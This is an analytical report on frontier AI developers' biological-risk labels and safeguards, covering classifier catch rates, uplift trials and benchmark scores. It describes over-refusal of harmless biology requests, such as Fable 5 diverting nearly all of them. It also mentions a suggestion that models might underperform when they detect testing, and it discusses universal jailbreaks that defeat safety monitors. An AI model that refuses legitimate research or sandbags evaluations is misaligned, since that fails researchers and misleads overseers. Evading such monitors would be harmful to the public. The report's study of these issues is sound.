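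OpenAI's High label triggers similar safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a second, slower model to decide whether to block an answer. On a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, the combined system caught 94.8% of those it should have flagged, compared with 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI also reviews accounts that show signs of dangerous use, and can restrict, suspend or ban them. Vetted organisations can apply for help with some higher-risk research, though never for the most dangerous categories. Like Anthropic, OpenAI protects the weights with access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

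OpenAI's newer models refuse far fewer harmless requests involving advanced biology. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of such requests, GPT-5.5 about 8%, and the three GPT-5.6 models between 1% and 2%. The GPT-5.6 models responded safely to slightly fewer of the most severe requests, between 94.3% and 95.0%, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. These figures cover only the models' own answers. The separate monitoring system can stop some of the remaining dangerous answers, but it can also block harmless ones.

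None of these percentages measures the share of harm prevented, which is *s* in the cost rule. OpenAI's test set is a mixture of hard cases, not a sample of real attacks. An attacker would also need many answers, and both companies expect a non-expert to need help over weeks or months. If a system missed 5.2% of dangerous requests at random, two in a row would get through about 0.3% of the time and a long series almost never. But the misses may not be random, because a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests, could let the whole series through. The companies therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks. If one exists, a high catch rate on single requests could greatly overstate the protection.

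Google DeepMind has described its safeguards in less detail. But it kept some on Gemini 3 Pro, which had no label, so a model without a label can still have safeguards.

### Different safeguards under one label

If every model has the label, an outsider may still learn something from the safeguards that come with it. Suppose the company in the example could add broader restrictions that raise the share of harm prevented from 80% to 96%, at an extra cost of 2 units. These would prevent another 20 units of harm, so they would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 10%. An outsider who knew these numbers could then use the safeguards to separate labelled models with probabilities between 1% and 10% from those above 10%.

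Anthropic and OpenAI both vary their safeguards in this way, though neither does it by a published formula.

| Model | Label | Who can use it | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 | General public | The set built for Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | General public | A broader set that also limits dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) |
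| Claude Fable 5.1 | CB-1 | General public | The same broader set |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Vetted users | Some limits relaxed for life-science work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | High | General public | Monitoring of conversations and of the model's internal activity |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High | General public | Monitoring of conversations only |

The comparison between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 is the most informative. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1, so neither the label nor those scores distinguish the two models much. Their safeguards differ because of Anthropic's separate judgment about new weapons, not because of a finer measurement of the models' ability to help with known weapons.

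Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its higher threshold, CB-2, but still chose the broader restrictions, citing the model's advanced capabilities in this area. thezvi accused Anthropic of dismissing signs of uplift when it judged the previous version, Mythos 5, against the threshold, while "imposing draconian classifiers on everything biological". If that is right, the safeguards reflected the company's level of concern better than its formal finding did.

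An outsider who took lighter safeguards as a sign of a weaker model would wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.1 was less capable than Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, but Anthropic gives the public the more restricted version, Fable, and vetted users the less restricted one, Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the next release of Mythos was also limited to vetted organisations.

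The rule for weighing preventable harm against lost work explains why one model can need two sets of safeguards. A group of vetted biologists is less likely to include an attacker than the general public is, so blocking their requests prevents less harm, and they lose more useful work when a filter stops them. If the preventable harm fell from 100 units to 5 and the loss of useful work stayed at 1, the cutoff would rise from 1% to 20%. Comparing two models' safeguards can therefore reveal a difference between the models only if the same kind of people can use both.

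The GPT-5.6 models pass that test, since all three are available to the public. OpenAI monitors conversations with each of them, but only Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities. The published biology results are consistent with this, since Sol scored highest on three of the four tests related to the High threshold and Terra on the fourth. But OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, so cost could also be part of the reason that Luna, the cheapest model, lacks them. The 94.8% catch rate is a single figure for the whole system, so it doesn't show whether Luna is less well protected.

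### What biologists lose

The most immediate objection is that precautions restrict people doing nothing wrong. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The launch drew a quick backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Anthropic defended the decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It said that dangerous and beneficial work can look alike, since developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. It had expected to frustrate legitimate users, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic also wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. This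 is a stronger claim than the one behind most CB-1 labels, which is that Anthropic cannot be sure whether a model could do so.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses and reported about 85% fewer diverted biology requests in its own tests. The improvement mainly helps students, clinicians and people with health questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research. The 85% figure is the drop in all diversions, so it doesn't show what share of harmless questions the classifier still diverts.

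The rule should count this lost research as part of *C*. If a broad filter blocked 30 units of useful research and would prevent 100 units of harm, a company would be right to use it only if the probability of that harm were above 30%. A company that defends such a filter by citing a 1% chance of catastrophe has left out most of the lost research. It can reduce that loss by making the filter more precise, sending questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them, or exempting vetted researchers. Anthropic has done all three. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

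Vetting helps less with researchers a company can't easily verify, such as those at small or new institutions. The company also chooses the values in the rule. It might set *C* too low because the loss of research would fall mostly on other people, but it could just as easily set *H* too low because most of the harm from an attack would too. The rule shows how to weigh *C* against *H*, but it is no reason to trust the company's numbers.

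### Safeguards that outsiders cannot see

If a label's purpose is to trigger safeguards, its value depends on whether those safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new safeguards, until April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed that the classifiers were off.

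Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the old conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from authorised safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world danger, but it raised its February estimate of biological risk from "very low" to "low". It also said that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

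An outsider relying on the ASL-3 label throughout that period would have been wrong about how well this traffic was protected. In the cost rule, the mistake would affect *s*. If safeguards that a company believes prevent 80% of harm actually prevent 40%, the remaining harm is three times as large as the company thinks. The company would still be right to label any model above 2%, even if the label gave false reassurance.

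Outsiders have tested some safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unusually detailed access to its monitoring system. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected to find more after OpenAI fixed the ones it had reported. That result doesn't carry over directly to biology, where OpenAI's monitor has a higher catch rate, but it shows how much a company can miss before outsiders test its safeguards. thezvi drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's August report, in which the same institute seemed to find new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods.

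This kind of testing is easier than measuring uplift, because a tester can send requests to a filter and count how many get through, without running a laboratory trial with novices. But filters are only part of the protection, and an outsider can't inspect weight security or the vetting of exempt customers in the same way. For safety reasons, Anthropic removed some details of its exemptions and its other safeguards from the public version of its February report.

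Outsiders also have little access to the judgments that determine which safeguards a model gets. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's finding that the model was below CB-2 but criticises the company for disclosing no independent assessment of its chemical and biological claims. The reviewers point out that Anthropic gave outside evaluators a version of the model to assess other risks. As a fairly cheap remedy, they suggest that an assessor see all the private evidence and publish only a conclusion.

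### When the trigger becomes routine

Once a company labels every new frontier model, its staff may apply the label without asking whether the safeguards still suit the model. The safeguards behind a label can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025 Anthropic presented ASL-3 as including offline monitoring, in which slower and more thorough classifiers look for jailbreaks after the event. By February 2026 Anthropic had made this a lower priority because it rarely produced anything staff could act on. That may have been a sensible use of resources, but a reader who knew only that a model was under ASL-3 would not have known about the change.

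The developers can reply that a routine precaution still protects people. A law requiring seat belts in every car saves lives without identifying which cars will crash. People also continue to try to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases don't show that any of these people could have built a weapon.

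A better sign that a trigger still affects a company's decisions is that the company makes a real sacrifice when the trigger applies. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, even though it expected complaints from customers it wanted to attract. It would have had little reason to do that if it regarded the trigger as a formality. When Anthropic labelled Haiku 5.5, it reused filters it had already built for Opus 5. This was presumably a much smaller sacrifice, so it gives outsiders less reason to believe that anyone weighed the decision afresh.

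## The view that most frontier models have really crossed the threshold

The saturation explanation is that the labels became common because more models gained the ability. Models kept improving at biology while the baselines for uplift stayed fixed, so a small model of late 2026 may be able to do what only a flagship could do in 2025. A company that labels its models by routine can therefore still be right about every one of them.

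The case for this view rests mainly on written tests, where leading models now outscore specialists. Trials that measured what people achieved with a model's help provide weaker support, especially those in laboratories.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical virology, some with images. SecureBio, which built the test, says the questions focus on troubleshooting experiments and require tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and rarely write down. SecureBio chose methods with both helpful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. OpenAI now gives the same expert average for its own set of 350 virology questions, which appears to be a version of this test.

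Respondents get credit for a question only if they select every true statement from a list and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used lists of 4 to 10 statements for this and similar tests. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on the VCT, although Anthropic notes that the questions were within their own specialities.

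The strict marking makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgments are independent, that person gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time. At 87% per statement, the figure rises to about 50%. So a model that doubles the experts' score is clearly better at this test, but it doesn't necessarily know twice as much.

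The table gives scores for eight models. The GPT-5.5 score comes from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version, and the others come from Anthropic's reports.

| Released | Model | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.9% |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
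| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% |
| | *Expert average* | *22.1%* |

The latest of these scores are from May 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the scores support the claim that the ability has spread. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same in SecureBio's testing. GPT-5.5 also beat the experts on SecureBio's tests of general molecular biology and of work with human pathogens.

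Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.5 at about 38% and Opus 4.6 at about 42%, six to ten points below Anthropic's own figures. Differences in test conditions may explain the gap. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of a model, including versions trained without refusals, and gives the model search tools for tests of knowledge.

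### A pass mark that every leading model passes

Anthropic treats the expert average of 22.1% as the mark of notable capability on the VCT. All eight models in the table exceed it, the weakest by more than 17 points. At least one older, unlabelled model also exceeded it, since Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o, from 2024, at about 30%. The mark therefore doesn't distinguish the leading models from one another, and it never separated labelled models from unlabelled ones.

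The scores themselves still carry information. Mythos Preview scored almost 18 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. If the 322 questions are a random sample of those SecureBio could have asked, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Smaller gaps mean little. For example, Opus 4.8 scored three points below Opus 4.7, although Anthropic found it better on nearly all its general tests.

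Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at either 22% or 50%. Anthropic could move the mark to 50%, which would split the table roughly in half, but the expert average at least has a meaning that doesn't depend on recent models' scores.

Anthropic's longer tests give the saturation view better support. In these, a model uses software tools to work through two multi-step virology tasks on a computer. Anthropic decided in advance that a score below 50% would help rule out the lower threshold and a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in. Sonnet 4.5 (89% and 88%) and Opus 4.5 (84.5% and 91.2%) both scored above 80% on both tasks, with credit for the best of five attempts.

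Anthropic had said only that it could not clearly rule out the risk for Sonnet 4.5. Judged by its own thresholds, it had somewhat more evidence than that wording suggests. However, Anthropic explains in its report on Opus 4.6 that even after a rule-in result, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence and make the decision. By May 2026 it was calling the 80% mark a sign of "notable capability" and no longer a rule-in threshold. Opus 4.8 then scored 77% and 89%, and Mythos Preview 81% and 94%.

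### From answering questions to completing an attack

The main objection to the saturation view is that an attacker has to do much more than answer questions. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into a sequence of stages, from planning and getting materials through technical work to delivery. If every stage has to succeed, the overall chance of success is a product:

overall chance = chance of stage 1 × chance of stage 2 × chance of stage 3 × …

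Each factor is the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product.

The table uses four stages and invented numbers. At first the person has a 60% chance of producing a sound plan but only a 1% chance of carrying out the practical work.

| Case | Planning | Materials | Practical work | Delivery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.12% |
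| Near-perfect planning | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.19% |
| Three routes to materials | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.21% |
| Practical work ten times as likely to succeed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.3% |

A model that makes the planning nearly perfect raises the overall chance of success by only 0.07 percentage points. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests mostly cover planning and design, while the later stages, which could matter most, have no agreed test. On this argument, a model can beat every virologist on the VCT and still add little to the danger.

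The argument is weaker when uplift is measured as a ratio, as it usually is in the companies' trials. In the example, near-perfect planning multiplies the overall chance of success by about 1.6, however hard the practical work is. The gain is small because planning already succeeded 60% of the time. If novices without AI produced a sound plan only 10% of the time, the same model would multiply their overall chance by 9.5. In the trial behind Opus 4's label, the group with only the internet scored 25% for its plans. This suggests that planning is hard for novices too, although a score is not a probability.

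Attackers may also have more than one way through a stage. If any of several independent routes will do, the stage fails only when all of them fail:

chance of the stage = 1 − (1 − chance of route 1) × (1 − chance of route 2) × …

Anterola and colleagues think that there are alternative routes for both getting materials and delivery, so a risk model that assumes a single route understates the danger. If three routes each work half the time, their formula gives an 87.5% chance that at least one works. But the formula treats the routes as independent, and a person who lacks skill may fail on all of them for the same reason.

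Persistence works in a similar way. Someone with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a novice may learn from each failure or repeat the same mistake 50 times.

Laboratory automation could do more to undermine the reassurance, because it makes practical work more like an information problem. In the example, a tenfold improvement in practical work raises the overall chance to 1.2%. Better planning then adds 0.7 percentage points, ten times what it added before. Anterola and colleagues point to systems that help non-specialists plan gene-editing experiments and to others that connect AI agents with smart glasses and robots. GPT-5.5 also did better than the median expert on SecureBio's test of writing code for a laboratory robot. None of this work demonstrates a complete attack.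 Anterola and colleagues conclude that the practical bottleneck is real for now but should be treated as a "monitored, time-limited assumption".

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no success rates to check such a model against. Trials with human participants are the nearest substitute, but each covers only some of the stages.

### Trials of planning and written work

Anthropic has run two series of written trials that are easy to confuse because both tested Opus 4. In one, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the results contributed to the model's ASL-3 label. In the other, scientists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol as a test for a higher threshold.

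The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of seven AI developers, describes the acquisition-planning trial. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and each group had 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to draft a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded against a detailed rubric. The group with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the group with only the internet. The institute credited none of the other six developers with a human uplift trial.

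The effect is large, even with such small groups. Anthropic contrasts it with a 2023 experiment of similar design, in which access to a language model made no statistically significant difference. Together the results fit the saturation view, since they suggest that models became useful for this kind of planning between 2023 and 2025. But the grades measured only documents, and The Stack, a technology publication, reported Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

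Participants in the expert-protocol trials wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that scientists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anterola and colleagues list the 1.82 next to a failed attempt to rule out CB-1, but it comes from the expert trial, not the acquisition-planning trial.

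Anthropic published the protocol results twice, with some differences.

| Model | Time allowed | Score, Nov 2025 report | Critical failures (of 18) | Score, Feb 2026 report | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 0.403 | 9.57 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 8.36 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 5.8 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | – | – | 0.52 | 6.6 |

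The unequal time limits make the raw scores hard to compare. In the November figures, participants with Opus 4.5 scored 34% higher than those with Opus 4, but they had twice as long. The improvement was only 8% when measured against each trial's own control group, which had the same time limit. The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on both measures. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. They also suggest that a model might underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

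Anthropic also changed one of its cutoffs. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had said that an uplift above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the uplift cutoff and averaged 5.8 failures. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure cutoff to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into physical work. That argument is reasonable, and critics of written tests would make it too, but the change also put the cutoff much further from the models' results.

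These trials provide little evidence about CB-1, which concerns people with basic technical training. The same is true of Anthropic's trial of creative biology, in which 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to design new workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

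Zhang and colleagues tested people closer to those the lower thresholds describe. They gave computer-based biology tasks to 57 novices. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and worked either with models or without them throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. When working with models, they could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Opus 4.

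Zhang and colleagues estimate that using models multiplied the novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

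Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. One long virology task showed no benefit from models. Novices scored 53% with them and 58% without, a difference too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper, and suspect this removed the need to search for information, which is where models help most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

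These results are good evidence that models can help novices reach expert level on written problems in biology. They don't show that the same novices could do an expert's work in a laboratory, a question that Zhang and colleagues leave open.

### Trials in a laboratory

Early laboratory trials were too small to answer that question. In 2024 Anthropic ran one with eight people and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts thought, but the protocols were fairly basic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure using either OpenAI's o1 model and the internet or the internet alone. The pilot was too small to yield statistically significant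 results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They had goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

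The five tasks together modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not significant (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

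The group with models did slightly better on other measures. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025), though this was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. Across the four main tasks, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

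Hong and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models most likely provide a modest benefit, but they may not help at all.

The participants' behaviour helps explain the weak result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in text. On one core task, models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task than those who used them less.

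### What the laboratory result implies for newer models

This trial matters for the first labels because its participants used some of the first labelled models. They had Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, both without the classifiers that protect the public versions. Most were undergraduates, so they resembled the people Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe. The control group could not use language models, which is close to the baselines the companies chose. If those models had given novices a very large advantage in the laboratory, the trial would probably have found it.

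The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks and about 40% of the group with models. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

By Bayes' rule, a non-significant result is only limited evidence that models have no effect. If someone initially thinks it equally likely that models have no effect and that they double the odds, a non-significant result should raise their confidence in "no effect" only from 50% to about 60%. This is because such a result would occur about 95% of the time if there were no effect and 64% of the time if the odds doubled. If the alternative were a tripling, their confidence should rise to about 78%. The actual result slightly favoured the internet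 group, so it supports "no effect" somewhat more strongly than non-significance alone would.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and could ask other people for help, which the trial prohibited.

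For models released since August 2025, the result is only a starting point. Better models could remove some of the obstacles it found. A model that makes fewer mistakes about materials would help most on the task where the 2025 models failed, and Hong and colleagues note that tools specialised for biology already make fewer such errors. People have also had more practice using models. Other obstacles, such as learning to handle cells without contaminating them, may last longer. Higher VCT scores are weak evidence that either kind of obstacle has been overcome, because models already beat the expert average on that test when the trial began, and their users still gained little.

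Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. None of the laboratory trials described here used a model released after August 2025. Anterola and colleagues report a later uplift trial of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, in which no single plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, but that trial also assessed only plans.

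### Saturation, inflation or both

The evidence for saturation is strong in written biology. Leading models passed the expert average on the VCT before most of the labels existed, they have improved since, and novices who use them can outscore specialists. If the thresholds required only expert-level answers about laboratory work, nearly every labelled model would be labelled correctly.

The thresholds are higher than that, because they concern help with actually producing a weapon. The 2025 labels went further than the evidence on that point. Opus 4 had helped people write much better plans, but the best laboratory trial, in which participants used Opus 4 and later GPT-5, found at most a modest benefit. Both companies said they were acting because they were uncertain, so this doesn't make the labels mistaken, but the first labels can't serve as proof that the models had this ability. Anthropic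 has since labelled many models by comparing them with those first labelled models.

Both processes have probably occurred since then. The models have become more capable, and Anthropic now says it thinks some of them, such as Sonnet 5, can give significant help. It has also labelled several models after automated tests alone, so it often applies the label on less direct evidence than it had for Opus 4. The strongest models of 2026 may well have fully crossed the lower threshold. The case is weaker for small models such as Haiku 5.5, whose label is based on written and computer-based tests of the kind that overstated what novices could do in 2025.

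A laboratory trial with a 2026 model could resolve much of the uncertainty, but it would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial with easier tasks could be smaller, but it would provide less evidence about the hardest stages, where the doubt is greatest.

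## What the lack of a label says about other developers and open-weight models

Published test results give regulators and customers little reason to treat an unlabelled model from another developer as a smaller biological risk. Some unlabelled models score as well as labelled ones on written biology tests. Labels no longer separate the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models from one another, and they don't cleanly separate the three companies' models from everyone else's either, because at least one other developer labels its models.

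### A fourth company that labels

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. In Meta's policy this means that a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario with a catastrophic outcome. With safeguards in place, Meta puts the remaining risk at "moderate or lower", which is the level at which it allows a release. A reader who saw only that final rating could easily take Muse Spark 1.1 for an unlabelled model. (Meta also uses the names CB-1 and CB-2, but for catastrophic outcomes in its own policy, not for Anthropic's thresholds.)

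The document's summary gives Meta's finding as "cannot rule out", which would make this a precautionary label, but a later passage on governance says the model reached the threshold. Meta had already made the high-risk finding for Muse Spark 1.0, and kept it for the new version because that version was built on 1.0 and was more capable on some tests. Anthropic extends its labels from model to model in much the same way.

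### What xAI published about Grok

xAI, which makes Grok and also trades as SpaceXAI, has published biology scores without applying a label. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives a score of 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), against a human baseline of 22%. It sets no pass mark. The card describes Grok as worse than people on a set of genetic cloning problems, although its own table shows the model ahead, at 67% to 60%. In response to the results, xAI added filters that block requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI attach this kind of safeguard to a label, but xAI added it without stating whether the model had reached a threshold.

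By August the score was higher and the finding was more definite. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 67.4% on the VCT and places the model below the safety thresholds in the company's framework, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Outsiders can't check this, because the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June doesn't say what biological score would cross a threshold. A model could also add little to what a virologist knows and still greatly help a student, so this reasoning doesn't show whether Grok 4.6 would meet CB-1 or High, which concern people with only basic training.

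The previous version of xAI's framework (2025) set one numerical threshold for biology. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. The threshold limits what a model reveals, regardless of what it knows, so a very capable model could pass with good enough filters. The June version removed this threshold.

Grok 4.7 followed in September with a larger base model. The launch announcement, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), gives no biological capability score, only a result on a biosafety benchmark, which SpaceXAI presents as evidence that the model helps with harmless work and refuses dangerous requests.

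### Similar scores, different labels

| Model | Released | VCT score | Who ran the test | Biological label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 39.7% | Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 41.6% | Meta | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47.0% | Anthropic | CB-1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Jul 2026 | 52.0% | Meta | "High risk" before safeguards |
| Grok 4.20 | Apr 2026 | 54% | xAI | None |
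| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI | None; "below" the company's thresholds |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.20 are the closest pair. Their scores differ by two points, which is less than the standard error of a single score, yet only one of the models has a label.

Different testers produced these scores, and it is hard to know how much that affects the comparison. Meta and SecureBio got almost the same result for GPT-5.5 (52.1% and 52.0%), but Meta scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.9% in an earlier report and 44.6% in July. Grok 4.6 is the hardest to compare, because SpaceXAI doesn't state which format of the test it used, and a version with one correct answer per question would be much easier. Even so, Grok 4.6 would only match Muse Spark 1.1 if its reported score were about 15 points too high.

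An outsider who ranked these models by label would put Grok 4.6 in the safest group, even though it scored highest on the VCT, the only biology test they have in common. This doesn't show that Meta was right and xAI wrong, because the VCT can't establish whether a model is dangerous and the two companies may have had other evidence.

Like Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.6 has safeguards but no label. It refused every dangerous biology request in SpaceXAI's own tests. In a separate benchmark that SpaceXAI reported, it refused 59.2% of the tasks designed to probe for misuse, so the safeguards offer real protection, but how much depends a good deal on who writes the requests.

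### The steps between a dangerous model and a label

A dangerous model gets a label only if its developer has a threshold, tests the model well enough to notice the danger, and publishes the finding. The chances multiply, as with the stages of an attack:

chance of a label = chance of a threshold × chance of adequate tests × chance of publication

Only models whose developers looked for biological risk and reported what they found could receive a label, so these models are not a fair sample of all models.

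Suppose half of all models are dangerous and safe ones never get a label. If a developer is 98% likely to complete each of the three steps, a dangerous model has a 94% chance of being labelled, and finding no label lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 6%. If the chances for the three steps are instead 80%, 70% and 70%, a dangerous model gets a label only 39% of the time, and finding none lowers the probability only to 38%. A developer with no threshold never applies a label, so a missing one is no evidence of safety and the probability stays at 50%.

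Grok 4 shows how the last step can fail. When Fortune (2025) asked xAI in July whether a system card for the model existed, the company did not respond. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 now puts Grok 4 at 55% on the VCT, higher than Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, models it released months later under ASL-3. In July 2025 an outsider would have seen neither a label nor a score for Grok 4, so they could not have told it apart from a model that was bad at biology.

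Other developers' models may lack a label because the developers have not published a safety policy that would define one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. The list includes Amazon, Meta and xAI, but not the French company Mistral or any Chinese developer.

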